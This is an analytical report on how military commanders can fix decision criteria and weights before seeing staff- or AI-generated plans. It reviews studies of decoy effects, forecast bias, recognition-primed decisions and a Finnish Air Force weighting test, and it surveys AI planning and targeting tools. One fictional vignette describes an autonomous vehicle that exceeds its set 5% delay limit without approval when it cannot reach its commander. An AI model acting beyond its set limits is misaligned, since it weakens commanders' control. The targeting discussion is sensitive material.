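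The hotel studies bear directly on throwaway plans. The third hotel was worse than one of the other two in every respect, but not worse than the other in every respect, and its presence made the hotel that beat it in every respect look better. Suppose Plan B loses one aircraft and spends 18 missiles, while Plan C loses two aircraft and spends 10 missiles. A staff officer who likes C adds a plan that loses three aircraft and spends 14 missiles. The new plan is worse than C on both counts, but worse than B only on aircraft. If the scoring ranges are fixed, adding it doesn't change the scores of B or C, but the commander may still come to like C more. Thinking about outcomes beforehand may help to prevent that.

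An analyst could do this for the raid in a few minutes. Before the staff presents any plan, the commander would look at a page of separate outcomes, such as losing zero, two or five aircraft, having 10 or 40 missiles left, and closing the airfield for six hours or two days. The page should not combine outcomes into anything that looks like a plan, because Carlson and Bond warn that even a little information about specific options can start a preference. They also expect that people can do without a prepared list only if they know the subject well enough to write a sensible one themselves.

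### Forecasts can still move

With the raid's ranges and weights fixed, Plan B leads Plan C by 0.85 to 0.83. Loss forecasts are averages over many ways the raid might go, so they can be fractions. If someone cuts the forecast for C from 2 aircraft to 1.5, C's score rises to 2/3 × 6.5/8 + 1/3 = 0.875, and C wins even though no criterion or weight has changed.

Smaller changes are enough to bring C level with B. This happens if C's forecast loss drops to 1.8 aircraft, if B needs 20 missiles instead of 18, or if an optimistic officer takes a tenth of an aircraft off C's losses and adds a tenth to B's. Miller and colleagues measured an average distortion in students of about 6% of their rating scale. The same share of a range from 0 to 8 aircraft is nearly half an aircraft, more than twice the change C needs. The comparison is loose, since the students' ratings mixed weights and scores, but it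 suggests that ordinary, unintended optimism could decide a close comparison.

Fixing the weights might even lead officers to shift their forecasts more, because an officer who wants C has no other way to favor it. None of the experiments above tested this.

Forecasts need separate protection, most obviously by having people make them without knowing the weights or the recommendation. These forecasters still need to see the plans, since they can't estimate losses for a raid without its route and timing. The officers who drafted a plan should not also forecast its losses. The weights can't be kept from the whole staff, who need to know the commander's priorities to develop good plans, but a small cell or officers borrowed from another headquarters could make the forecasts and pass on only the numbers.

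Asking officers to ignore what they know is a poor substitute. One remedy in the contest told participants how orchestras audition musicians behind screens and invited them to cover each photograph with a hand. It had no measurable effect on favouritism. *Blinding Evaluations of Scientific Evidence Reveals and Reduces Partisan Biases* (Celniker, 2022) examined blinding when people judge scientific evidence, which is closer to forecasting than hiring is.

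Where blinding isn't practical, a staff can commit to its sources before learning which plan they favour. Ebersole (2019), in *Pre-commitment and Updating Beliefs*, tested a similar procedure with parents and people who expected to become parents. They read about studies comparing home care with day care, some of which assigned children to care at random while others matched similar children statistically. Participants who judged the methods after learning the results found fault with whichever study contradicted what they already believed about child care. Among participants who said which method they considered more valid before learning the results, prior beliefs no longer had this effect.

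Part of this is guaranteed by the design, since a rating given before the results can't depend on them. More tellingly, people who committed early also changed their beliefs more when the evidence went against them, which suggests they stood by their ratings even when the ratings were inconvenient.

Before estimating losses for Plan C, the staff could agree whether the estimates will come from a simulation or from the last month of sorties, and what they will do if the two disagree. The experiment supports this kind of rule as a guard against prior beliefs, for example a conviction that low-level attacks always work. It couldn't show whether commitment restrains wishful thinking, because participants' hopes about child care had not affected their judgements to begin with, according to a reanalysis by Tierney and colleagues.

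A staff that writes down its expected losses before the war game can also see afterwards how wrong it was. In Ebersole's earlier experiments, people predicted how well they would do on a hard anagram task. Those who reported their prediction only after the task gave one closer to their actual result than those who predicted beforehand, and they revised their opinion of their own verbal ability less. Without a written forecast, a staff will probably remember having been nearly right.

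The staff can also show the commander how easily the ranking could change. "B wins unless C loses fewer than 1.8 aircraft" is more informative than scores of 0.85 and 0.83, because the commander can see which number is worth debating.

### Deciding before the machine recommends

A commander could commit to criteria before seeing a list of AI-generated plans, or go further and choose a preferred plan first. There is little evidence that choosing first works, though it is the more familiar safeguard against simply following a machine.

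In the 2026 experiments on forecasts and stock rankings described earlier, people gave their own answer first and still moved towards the AI system's answer. The results don't show how far the same people would have moved if they hadn't answered first.

Choosing an option first may also create a favourite. The British family doctors had named a diagnosis before they saw the software's list, and the list slightly reinforced that diagnosis. Committing to criteria first avoids this, provided the commander doesn't choose them with a plan already in mind.

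In the contest, telling participants that they would have to explain one of their decisions afterwards, picked at random, changed neither accuracy nor favouritism. Reasons given in advance might work differently. A commander who has written "keep enough missiles for a second raid" can check whether the software's argument for a plan addresses that point or brings in a new one. The experiment on moral advice suggests that such a record could be most useful where the software also gives its reasons, but nobody seems to have measured this.

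No published experiment appears to have had commanders commit to criteria before an AI system showed them options. Such an experiment would not be hard to run. Officers would set ranges and weights for a mission, and a random half would have to keep to them. The software would then recommend to each officer the plan that ranked second under that officer's own weights. Researchers could count how many officers took the recommendation, and check whether those who did had changed a weight, challenged a forecast or overruled the score. A third group would give its weights only after seeing the recommendation, which would show how far criteria shift when they aren't fixed beforehand.

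### From applicants and hotels to a headquarters

The hiring experiments' definition of an error is what applies least well to commanders. An applicant's sex or looks have nothing to do with the job, so any influence they have is a mistake, and every decision in the contest could be scored as right or wrong. A commander's liking for a plan usually has something to do with the plan. An officer who gives more weight to speed after seeing a fast plan may be rationalizing, or may have understood for the first time what speed makes possible. A commitment to criteria that prevents the rationalizing also keeps the officer from acting on the new understanding.

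Participants in the contest applied one rule to 64 similar cases, and most of the benefit probably came from consistency. A commander applies the criteria only once, to three plans or perhaps a dozen. With so few cases, a rule can do less to even out careless judgements, and one bad forecast matters more.

Experience doesn't seem to remove the bias or stop the remedies from working. In the contest's last round, 2,162 people who said they had hired employees, most with more than a year's experience, showed the same favouritism as everyone else, and the same remedies worked on them. Hiring is very different from commanding a brigade, but this result gives no support to the idea that experienced decision-makers have less need to commit to criteria first, or would benefit less from doing so.

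Social pressure could make commanders either more or less likely to keep to their criteria. The students and online volunteers committed in private, a few minutes before choosing, with nothing at stake. A commander commits in front of a staff, hours or days ahead, and then has the authority to change the criteria. The audience might make the commitment hold better than any in these experiments. But if the subordinates who supply the forecasts know which plan the commander likes, they may be reluctant to point out that the weights favor another.

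The consumer findings probably transfer better, because they concern how people react to an inferior option or a change of wording, which doesn't depend on a shopper's values. They do depend on familiarity. Students know how much they value a swimming pool on holiday, and an air commander has a similar sense of how bad it is to lose two aircraft. But the commander may have no such sense of how much worse it is to close an airfield for nine hours than for six, and seeing the figures beforehand won't provide one.

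## What commanders can say before they see a plan

Committing to weights early helps only commanders who already have priorities. Some research suggests that experienced commanders decide without weighing objectives against each other, and other research suggests that people form many of their preferences only when asked. However, in a small Finnish Air Force test, two commanders gave weights before their staffs began planning, and rated the resulting plans as closer to their intent than plans made without the weights.

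### Deciding without comparing

In the mid-1980s the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues interviewed fireground commanders, the officers in charge at the scene of a fire, about more than 30 difficult incidents. Klein (1997) recounts in *Making Decisions in Natural Environments* that the commanders reported making no comparisons between options, although the researchers had expected to hear about hurried comparisons between a few. The commanders had made more than 80% of their decisions in under a minute, while the situation changed about five times per incident.

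The team built the recognition-primed decision model from 156 decision points. In this model, an experienced commander recognises a situation as a familiar kind and so knows which goals are reasonable, which cues to watch, what will probably happen next and which action is typical. If events don't match these expectations, the commander reconsiders what kind of situation it is. Before acting, the commander may imagine carrying out the typical action and look for ways it could fail. If they find a flaw they can't fix, they consider the next most typical action, and they stop at the first one that works.

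In this account, commanders don't weigh one objective against another. They get their goals from recognising the situation, so a commander who has to say the day before how many casualties they would accept to avoid an hour's delay is answering about a situation they haven't yet recognised.

Klein's team also tested whether the first idea people have is a good one. They showed 16 skilled chess players four difficult positions each and noted the first move each player mentioned. Panels of grandmasters had already awarded points to the playable moves, which made up 20 of the 124 legal moves in those positions. Of the 64 first moves, 41 (about two-thirds) were among those 20, compared with the one-sixth expected from random choice. But chess players all want the same thing, so they can recognise a winning move without deciding how much of one objective to give up for another, whereas an air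 commander choosing between aircraft and missiles has to make that trade-off.

According to Klein, recognition accounts for 50% to 95% of decision points in studies of experienced people, including tank platoon leaders, firefighters and brigade planners. Much of this evidence comes from interviews, and Klein concedes that people may distort their explanations. Commanders may also weigh things without noticing. A commander who drops an action because too many people would die has applied a limit, even if they would describe it as seeing that the action wouldn't work. Klein's model doesn't explain where that limit comes from. An analyst could ask for the limit in advance, with a question such as "At what losses would you call this off?"

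Klein himself says that comparing options makes sense when people have plenty of time, have to justify the choice to others, need to settle a conflict between colleagues with different priorities, or want the best option rather than just a workable one. He cites the Denver police department's choice of a type of bullet, which had to satisfy both officers and citizens. A division staff with two days and three plans meets several of these conditions. So does a commander with a dozen machine-generated plans, who will probably have to explain the choice and has no reason to stop at the first plan that works.

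Klein also argues that when two options are hard to tell apart, it usually doesn't matter which one a person picks, but the commander needs a rough exchange rate between aircraft and missiles to know whether two plans are that close. In the raid example, Plan B beat Plan C by only 0.85 to 0.83, so by Klein's reasoning the commander could pick either. But the gap is small only because the commander valued an aircraft at 10 missiles, which makes C worse than B by the equivalent of 2 missiles. At 25 missiles per aircraft, C is worse by 17.

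### Officers in planning exercises

Staff officers have more time than firefighters, but they don't seem to compare options much either. Thordsen, Galushka and colleagues (1990), in *A Knowledge Elicitation Study of Military Planning*, followed three U.S. Army planning exercises at division, brigade and battalion level. They divided five hours of one exercise, a computer-driven battle at Fort Hood, Texas, into 64 segments for analysis. The planners compared several options in only one of 27 decisions. Nearly 93% of the kinds of information they used were directly available, and they never asked the intelligence officer for data on what the enemy was doing.

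Fallesen (1993), in *Overview of Army Tactical Planning Performance Research*, explains that the count of one in 27 covers a single battalion staff's decisions about choosing and placing obstacles, which are only part of a plan. The planners considered an alternative only when their first idea proved unworkable, and none of them weighed options on several criteria. People often quote the count as if it described how commanders choose plans, but it is weak evidence of what a commander would do with three complete plans.

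Fallesen's review does include evidence about whole plans. In one study, officers always selected the first course of action they developed. A division headquarters considered one course of action in three of its seven planning cycles and two in the other four. An analysis of decisions in the 1973 Yom Kippur War found that commanders usually adopted the first option raised, and that others came up later, when the first looked unfeasible.

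Officers may gain little from comparing options. James Lussier ran experiments at an Army staff school in which groups tried to solve a resource problem in one of three ways. Some were encouraged to compare several options side by side, some worked as they naturally would, and some quickly picked a candidate solution and then improved it. The encouragement made groups somewhat more likely to compare options but didn't improve their solutions, while picking early led to much better ones. Lussier thought this was because choosing a concept is only the start of the work on a detailed plan, and he allowed that comparison suits some other problems. Officers in related experiments also had trouble finding and using criteria.

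The pairs in the 1992 Army experiment who could work as they liked did something similar. They compared the northern and southern plans repeatedly on different features, as if searching for one that would separate the plans. That is a sensible way to save effort, since a criterion on which two plans tie can't decide between them. But it makes the criteria depend on the options, and the feature that separates two plans most clearly may be one the commander hardly cares about.

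Researchers in these studies mostly recorded what officers did and seldom asked them what they valued, so an officer who never stated a trade-off may still have been able to state one. The Swedish officer Peter Thunholm gives a better reason to doubt that officers can state everything they value. In *Ett steg mot en föreskrivande modell för militärt taktiskt beslutsfattande* ("a step towards a prescriptive model for military tactical decision-making", 2000), he argues that an officer's preference for fighting in a certain way can be legitimate even if the officer can't consciously derive it from anything. People can respond to complex patterns that they aren't aware of having understood. If so, some of what an experienced commander knows will never appear in a list of weights, and a plan that scores badly may still be the right one.

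Thunholm also considers it unworkable to have officers put numbers on their uncertainty, because they usually lack the experience for it. But an officer could be very bad at estimating the chance that the enemy reserve arrives within an hour and still know how many missiles they would use to save an aircraft. Thunholm's own planning method, which he built on Klein's work, also requires the commander to state aims. One of his six standards for judging any planning method is a clear statement of the goal, and he cites some evidence that organisations perform better when they know what their commander wants.

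### Preferences that come from the question

*The construction of preference* (Slovic, 1995) raises a deeper objection, that people often construct their preferences while someone is eliciting them and don't just reveal preferences they already had. The evidence comes partly from experiments in which two ways of asking should give the same answer but don't. In the classic case, people choose a bet with a good chance of a small prize over one with a poor chance of a large prize, then put a higher price on the second bet. Slovic asks in what sense preferences exist if different procedures rank the options differently.

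This suggests that the weights a commander gives before seeing any plans partly reflect how the analyst phrased the questions. Waiting for the plans wouldn't avoid the problem, because seeing three plans and a recommendation also shapes preferences, as the inferior hotels and opening facts did in the earlier experiments. If every procedure shapes the answer, the commander should want the one with the fewest irrelevant influences. Questions about stated ranges, asked before anyone has a favourite plan, at least can't push the commander towards a particular plan.

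There is also evidence that people's preferences return to a baseline after a decision. In an earlier experiment by Dan Simon, people's ratings drifted towards the job offer they chose. Simon (2008) found that such changes faded to the original level within a week in one experiment and within 15 minutes in another. He and his colleagues concluded that people construct preferences for the decision at hand and aren't bound by them in later ones. Weights that a commander gives just after choosing a plan are therefore likely to reflect that plan, and they may no longer hold by the next morning. Weights given in a calm period before planning starts should be closer to the baseline. However, the experiments didn't involve commanders, and they don't show that baseline preferences are wise.

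### Two Finnish commanders

Asking the same person a question in several ways and comparing the answers is a practical test of how much the wording matters. In *Communicating Commander's Intent in a Chain of Command With Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis*, Virtanen, Mansikka and colleagues (2026) did this with two officers whose duties included commanding air operations for the Finnish Air Force.

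The researchers wanted to know whether weights could help preserve a commander's intent as it passes down the chain of command. In the Finnish system, the commander writes a short, broad intent. Staff at an air operations centre turn it into possible courses of action, a control and reporting centre chooses one and adds detail, and fighter squadrons turn that into tactics. Staff at each level interpret the words they receive and have little time to ask the level above what it meant.

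A review of the literature on air warfare produced ten candidate objectives. After interviewing the two commanders and a group of experts, the researchers kept three: losing few aircraft, destroying enemy aircraft and saving missiles. They measured these by the number of own aircraft lost, enemy aircraft lost and missiles launched. The commanders then read briefings for two operations, in each of which 16 fighters had to protect a ground target from an attacking force 50% larger. For each operation, they wrote a statement of intent and weighted the criteria using five methods. The cells below show the weights on own survival, enemy kills and missiles saved, in that order.

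| Method | A, operation 1 | A, operation 2 | B, operation 1 | B, operation 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMARTER (ranking only) | 0.61, 0.28, 0.11 | 0.61, 0.11, 0.28 | 0.61, 0.11, 0.28 | 0.61, 0.11, 0.28 |
| Direct rating | 0.60, 0.25, 0.15 | 0.65, 0.10, 0.25 | 0.50, 0.20, 0.30 | 0.50, 0.20, 0.30 |
| Swing | 0.47, 0.29, 0.24 | 0.53, 0.16, 0.31 | 0.44, 0.26, 0.30 | 0.45, 0.23, 0.32 |
| SMART | 0.67, 0.22, 0.11 | 0.63, 0.05, 0.32 | 0.79, 0.05, 0.16 | 0.77, 0.04, 0.19 |
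| AHP | 0.78, 0.14, 0.08 | 0.72, 0.05, 0.23 | 0.73, 0.08, 0.19 | 0.71, 0.10, 0.19 |

Each commander put the criteria in the same order by every method. This is limited evidence of a stable ranking, because both entered all their answers on one spreadsheet and would have remembered which criterion they had put first. The weights varied a great deal between methods. Commander A's weight on survival in the first operation ranged from 0.47 to 0.78. Going from worst to best on survival was worth about twice as much to A as going from worst to best on missiles by swing weighting, and nearly ten times as much by AHP.

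Some of the spread comes from the methods. In all four columns, survival got its lowest weight under swing weighting, which fits the earlier finding that this method underweights the most important criteria. Commander B's weights for the two operations never differed by more than 0.03 under any one method, so B's answers depended far more on the method than on the mission. This fits Slovic's account, in which each way of asking has its own systematic effect. It also suggests that B had a fairly steady underlying opinion, unless B simply repeated the first set of numbers.

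Commander A changed priorities between operations, ranking enemy kills second in the first and last in the second, where saving missiles mattered more. An air force therefore couldn't ask its commanders for weights once and keep them on file. Commanders can give weights before they see any plans, but only once they know the mission.

Both commanders thought direct rating and swing weighting expressed their preferences best. They found ranking the easiest but knew it didn't show how much more one criterion mattered than another. They considered AHP's pairwise comparisons impractical.

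### What the weights did to the plans

Two groups of staff officers then planned the operations. One had only the commander's written intent, as usual, while the other also had the weights and a model that scored 2,041 courses of action, each a combination of firing distance, turn-away distance and spacing between flights. Experienced pilots, controllers and other specialists flew all the plans in a simulator the air force uses for training. The commanders watched recordings and rated from 1 to 5 how well each operation had followed their intent, without knowing how the staff had planned it.

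| Commander and operation | Staff worked from | Enemy aircraft lost | Own aircraft lost | Missiles fired | Match with intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, operation 1 | Words | 8 | 2 | 13 | 2 |
| | Words and weights | 24 | 1 | 28 | 4 |
| A, operation 2 | Words | 24 | 3 | 36 | 2 |
| | Words and weights | 12 | 0 | 18 | 4 |
| B, operation 1 | Words | 21 | 2 | 38 | 3 |
| | Words and weights | 12 | 0 | 18 | 5 |
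| B, operation 2 | Words | 7 | 1 | 18 | 2 |
| | Words and weights | 12 | 0 | 18 | 5 |
| Total | Words | 60 | 8 | 105 | |
| | Words and weights | 60 | 1 | 82 | |

Virtanen and colleagues emphasise that the plans made with weights fired fewer missiles, 82 against 105, but the difference in losses is more striking. Both sets of plans destroyed 60 enemy aircraft, but the plans made with weights lost one aircraft and the others lost eight. Survival was the top priority for both commanders. The results also reflected Commander A's change in priorities between operations. In the first, A put kills above saving missiles, and the weighted plan fired more missiles and shot down three times as many aircraft as the unweighted plan. In the second, A put saving missiles above kills, and the weighted plan fired half as many missiles and shot down half as many aircraft.

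Commander B had given kills the lowest weight, but told the researchers that kills and own losses had been the main considerations in rating the plans. The figures suggest that B had not changed criteria after seeing the results. In the second operation both plans fired 18 missiles, so only kills and losses could distinguish them. In the first, B gave the better rating to the plan with fewer kills, as B's weights implied.

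The test is still far from showing that commanders in general can state useful weights. Three of the four weighted plans had identical results, with 12 enemy aircraft destroyed, no friendly aircraft lost and 18 missiles fired. The commander had ranked the criteria in the same order in all three, so the staffs probably arrived at much the same plan, and the results are closer to two successes than four. Virtanen and colleagues also did not report repeated runs, and luck could account for an aircraft or two in a single run.

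The weights may also deserve only part of the credit. The officers who had them also had a model in which five experts had ranked every course of action on every criterion, while the other officers relied on their own judgement. A third group, given the weights on paper but no model, would have shown how much the weights helped on their own.

A further difficulty is that the model turned each plan's place in the experts' ranking into a score, so the scale for survival ran from the worst of 2,041 plans to the best, and nobody stated it as a number of aircraft. The weights therefore don't show how many missiles either commander would use to save one aircraft. The researchers believe that the commanders understood the ranges well anyway, but warn that others might not.

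Commander B's second operation may not have needed precise weights. All five sets of weights gave the top rank to the same plan, in which every flight fired from long range, and the next four plans differed only in having one flight fire from medium range. But in the raid example, changing one word in an AHP answer changed the winning plan. How precise the weights must be depends on how the plans differ, and a staff can find that out only by varying the weights once the plans exist.

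The conditions were also favorable. The commanders had helped choose the three criteria, which they dealt with every day, and the researchers had listed every option before anyone asked the commanders for weights. The enemy followed fixed rules, and the model ignored geography. A system that generates plans freely could produce one with consequences that none of the three criteria covered. The researchers call the test exploratory and draw no general conclusions from it.

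### Words that subordinates read differently

The plans made from words alone did badly partly because a written intent is hard to act on. In a study by Shattuck and Woods, whose work Virtanen and colleagues cite, four U.S. battalion commanders wrote orders for the same defensive mission, and four company commanders in each battalion wrote their own orders based on them. The researchers then gave every company commander two reports of unexpected events. In one, the company couldn't complete its task, but the battalion could still achieve its larger aim. In the other, the company had finished its task easily and had to decide what to do next. The battalion commanders had already said what they would expect in each case.

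The company commanders did what their commander wanted in 17 of the 32 cases, or 53%, in the battalion commanders' judgement. In three of those 17, the company commander had misread the information and got the right answer by luck. In another three, the battalion commanders accepted responses quite different from their own because the subordinates were thinking along the right lines. Excluding these six from the matches leaves 11 of 32, or 34%. Time spent together made no visible difference, though some of the officers had served under their battalion commander for a week and others for almost two years.

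A commander who accepts a different answer isn't necessarily making a mistake, since an intent is supposed to leave subordinates some room to decide. But the study shows that commanders can know what they want and still fail to communicate it. The battalion commanders could easily say what should happen once they faced a concrete event, and the researchers thought the written orders contained enough for a company commander to work it out. The company commanders who got it right generally went back to the intent statement, unlike most of those who got it wrong.

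Numerical criteria and weights would have prevented only some of these failures. One company commander chose a move there was no time to make. Others disagreed with their battalion commander about what a doctrinal term such as "delay" meant. A criterion with a definition and a unit, such as hours until the enemy reaches a line, would have helped them. Weights help only when a subordinate faces a trade-off, and they are of little use to an officer who doesn't open the order.

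A brigade commander's experience at the Army's National Training Center in California suggests a better way to ask about priorities. His written intent was a long paragraph, mostly instructions to each battalion, which left his subordinates little freedom. Later, a battalion commander with a real conflict to resolve asked him what mattered. The brigade commander answered in two sentences, naming one task and saying that another unit wouldn't get through unless that task went right. An analyst can present invented conflicts of this kind before any plans exist, and swing weighting questions do much the same.

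Fallesen's review suggests that the problem was common. In a 1992 summary of Army training exercises at brigade level and below, 68% of fire support missions went ahead without a clear understanding of the commander's intent.

### Trade-offs that commanders settle in advance

Armed forces already settle some trade-offs before anyone drafts a plan. For instance, a peacekeeping force's rules of engagement typically forbid deadly force until someone has shown hostile intent. Soldiers at a checkpoint therefore face more risk so that bystanders face less. Their superiors accept this trade-off in advance for every encounter, without having to put a number on anyone's life.

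In American joint operations, the commander also decides in advance what share of the flying, by percentage or order of priority, should go to gaining control of the air, attacking far behind the front and supporting ground troops. Planners then assign the individual missions. The percentages allocate flights rather than measure how much the commander values each goal. A commander may give 60% of the flights to destroying air defences only because nothing else can start until the defences are gone. A staff that treated the 60% as a value weight would keep favouring plans that hit radars that no longer threatened anyone.

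The most disputed example is the "noncombatant casualty cut-off value" that U.S. forces formerly used. It was the number of expected civilian deaths above which a strike needed approval from a higher level. Below that number, a commander closer to the fighting could approve the strike. The cut-off set a priority before any particular target came up, and a busy headquarters could apply it in minutes.

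Critics object that nobody can judge proportionality in advance. Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, an attack is unlawful if its expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. That advantage differs from one target to the next, so the same number of expected civilian deaths could be excessive for a supply truck but not for a launcher about to fire on a city. A single cut-off for expected deaths ignores this difference. Officers may also come to see any strike below the cut-off as acceptable.

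Defenders of the cut-off can answer that it decided only who had to approve a strike, and that the approver still had to weigh the harm against the advantage. That answer works as long as approvers do the weighing, which is hardest to ensure when they have many targets and little time.

A weight in an additive model has the opposite fault. It sets harm against advantage, as the law requires, but lets a large enough advantage make up for any number of deaths, at a rate someone fixed before seeing the case. A commander could avoid both faults by setting a number of deaths in advance and using it only to stop plans. The staff would have to bring any plan above that number to the commander in person, and would still have to justify the harm for each target when a plan falls below it.

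## Giving stated criteria to a system that generates plans

A commander who has settled on objectives, ranges, weights and limits still has to decide how much of this to give the software that drafts the plans. Given the weights, the software can build plans around them, but it may leave out a plan the commander would have preferred. Without them, it relies on criteria its designers chose.

### What the commander enters and what the designers chose

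*COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) describes an early planning tool built on a large language model. The user enters a mission objective, a description of the terrain and a list of friendly and enemy units with their positions. In the test, the objective was to move a task force across a river by several bridges, destroy all hostile forces and seize an area on the far side, with no mention of the task force's own losses. The standing instructions required the model to explain why each plan was feasible, acceptable, suitable and different from the others. "Acceptable" meant that the plan balanced cost and risk against the advantage gained, so the value of a lost unit was left to the model.

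The researchers tested the plans in a modified version of the video game StarCraft II, running 50 simulated battles for each version of the tool. They added 10 points to the score for each unit that advanced over a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed, and subtracted 10 for each unit that retreated over a bridge or was lost. Losing a friendly unit therefore counted as much as destroying an enemy unit, but the model's instructions did not state this weighting.

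Even without human feedback, the text-only version had a higher average score than earlier AI methods, but its plans lost more friendly units. Goecks and Waytowich suggest this was because the tool gave each unit a single order at the start, while the other methods could steer units throughout the battle. That is plausible, but the vague instructions may also have contributed. Running the same battles with a casualty limit in the prompt would have separated the two explanations. The tool used GPT-4 Turbo, which newer models have long overtaken. A newer model would probably make more sensible guesses, but it would still have to guess whatever the instructions left out.

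Park, Shim and Kim (2026), in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, propose a more complete system, which they have not yet tested. Its inputs are the order from the higher headquarters and live information about the enemy. A language model extracts the tasks, the constraints and the intent of the commanders one and two levels up. The system then generates plans, simulates each against the enemy's most likely plan and compares them on probability of success, estimated damage rates and reliability.

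These three criteria stay the same whatever the mission, and the design has no step for the commander using the system to add others. Park and colleagues don't give weights either. They describe considering the plans' strengths and weaknesses together, but also selecting the plan with the highest likelihood of success. These rules can favor different plans. The second would choose a plan with a 90% chance of success that loses half a battalion over one with an 88% chance that loses a tenth of it. They leave the final decision to the commander and want the system to explain its results, but explaining how a plan did on these three criteria won't help a commander who cares about another one.

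In a fictional story in Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues' *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), a soldier needs surgery and aircraft can't reach the unit. The commander tells an autonomous ground vehicle what the evacuation must achieve before it proposes any routes. The vehicle then offers a fast route over open ground, a partly covered one, and a slow, well-hidden one, with figures for travel time, chance of detection, energy use, chance of breakdown and complexity. After trying different settings, the commander picks the partly covered route and orders the vehicle to put concealment before speed. The vehicle must report back if a deviation from the route adds more than 5% to the travel time.

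The commander in the story states the objectives before seeing any route, but decides how to trade concealment against speed only afterwards. The purpose of the trip is to save the soldier, but the figures don't include the soldier's chance of survival, so the commander has to infer it from the travel time. A commander who had written down the criteria first would probably have asked for that figure.

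Later a fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7% to the travel time. The vehicle requests permission, but the message doesn't get through, so it takes the detour, and the commander approves it afterwards. The 5% limit set when the vehicle should ask, but once it couldn't reach the commander, it also needed a figure for how many minutes of delay concealment was worth.

### Tools and trials

In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write that U.S. Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude through Palantir's Maven Smart System in Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran. According to Park and colleagues, Claude helped to analyse intelligence and prioritise potential targets. In *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*, Tucker (2026) reports on another tool for commanders.

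The most detailed published figures come from DASH, a series of U.S. Air Force trials that compare software with human crews. In one trial, the software produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while the crew took 16 minutes to produce three, according to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. Not all of the software's plans were fully viable. The Department of War says that two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem.

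In the next trial, software produced plans in under a minute that accounted for risk, fuel, time, routes and the mix of forces. Nellis Air Force Base reports that 97% of the best software's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of human plans, which took about 19 minutes. ClearanceJobs' *The Air Force's Fastest Combat Weapon Isn't a Jet, It's AI* (2026) reports that seven teams took part, six of them from industry, so the 97% is the best of several results. Breaking Defense (2026) contrasts this result with other Air Force tests in which planning algorithms made subtle errors.

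These figures show that software can quickly write plans that would work. They don't show whether the plans matched a particular commander's priorities, since a plan can work and still use fuel to avoid risks the commander would have accepted.

Some tools have a built-in priority. *Defense startup's AI aims to make every munition count* (Terrill, 2026) reports on a product from Smack Technologies meant to help commanders decide which targets to strike and in what order. A buyer should ask how many aircraft the software would risk to save a missile.

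Thunderforge is a planning platform from Scale AI and partners that U.S. commands in Europe and the Pacific have piloted, according to *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025). *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that planning teams in independent tests finished mission analysis 36% faster, with work as good as or better than that of control groups, but it doesn't name the testing organisation. Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, an advertisement, applies the same figure to all planning time. U.S. Army staffs also set their criteria during mission analysis, so while saving time on reading orders has no drawback, saving time on the commander's own thinking about priorities may have one.

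### Three ways to use the commander's criteria

Suppose the air commander planning the raid has fixed the ranges and weights, so that one aircraft is worth 10 missiles. The staff can give the software both the criteria and the weights, give it only the criteria, or withhold both and use them only to judge the finished plans.

| What the software gets | What it can tailor | Options that may be missing | Who supplies the scores |
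|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria and weights | Every detail of a plan | Plans that would win under slightly different weights | The software, while it searches |
| Criteria only | A spread of plans, from aircraft-saving to missile-saving | Good compromises, if the software shows only a few plans | The software, though the staff can rescore the plans |
| Neither | Plans that fit the mission, terrain and limits | Plans that do unusually well on the commander's criteria | Staff or a separate simulation |

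The software drafts a plan, forecasts its losses and missile use, and calculates the total. It then changes a detail and keeps the change if the total falls. If an aircraft is worth 10 missiles, Plan B's total is 28 missiles (one aircraft and 18 missiles), Plan C's is 30 and Plan A's is 50. The software returns Plan B, perhaps with several near-copies that use a different approach route.

A commander who really meant 7 missiles per aircraft might never see Plan C. The two Finnish commanders' weights showed that errors of this size are normal. In that test, though, the weights only ranked existing plans, so the staff could have changed the weights and looked again. A search tailored to one set of weights may never generate the plans that would have won under others. Running the search several times with different weights would help. At 5, 10 and 40 missiles per aircraft, it would return Plans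 C, B and A respectively.

The software also has to score its own plans, since it can't search without forecasts. The more plans it scores, the more likely it is that the top plan ranks first because its forecast was optimistic. For example, if 300 plans are equally good and the loss forecast for each is typically off by half an aircraft in either direction, the plan that looks best will seem about 1.4 aircraft better than it is, assuming the errors are independent and normally distributed. With only three plans, the figure is about 0.4. Similar plans share many of the same errors, so the real effect is probably smaller, but it is a strong reason to have someone else forecast the losses again for the few plans that reach the commander.

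If the software is given the criteria but not the weights, it can't identify the best plan overall, so it looks for efficient plans. A plan is efficient if no other plan does at least as well on every criterion and better on at least one. A, B and C are all efficient, so the commander receives all three and applies the recorded weights to them.

With more criteria, the list soon becomes too long to read. If 300 plans varied at random and independently on each criterion, about 6 of them would be efficient on two criteria, 21 on three and 84 on five. Someone then has to cut 84 plans down to a handful. A rule such as "show the five most balanced" implicitly weights the criteria, so the commander should choose that rule too. One sensible rule is to show the best plan on each criterion plus the plan that scores highest on the recorded weights, which the staff can pick out after the search.

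The software can be given the mission, the terrain, the forces and any limits, but neither criteria nor weights. The staff then score its plans afterwards, much as they would in a decision matrix. Maathuis and Ambtman built a tool for this stage in *Fuzzy AHP Model for Courses of Action Comparison in Military Operations*. Three experts compare the criteria in pairs, then compare three finished plans in pairs on each criterion. The model turns each verbal answer into a small range of numbers to reflect its vagueness, and adds up the results.

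The designers took the six criteria (simplicity, manoeuvre, security, surprise, stealth and proportionality) from the literature, and the experts supply both weights and scores. To commit in advance, a commander would have to replace the criteria and give the weights before the experts saw any plan. Surprise and stealth overlap, since a force that nobody detects usually surprises the enemy.

Another advantage of keeping the weights from the software is that it can't tailor its arguments to them. A system that knows the commander cares most about aircraft can begin its case for any plan with aircraft, and the reasons that come with AI advice seem to influence people. But without the weights, nothing directs the system to look for an unusual plan that saves aircraft, such as one that replaces half the sorties with drones.

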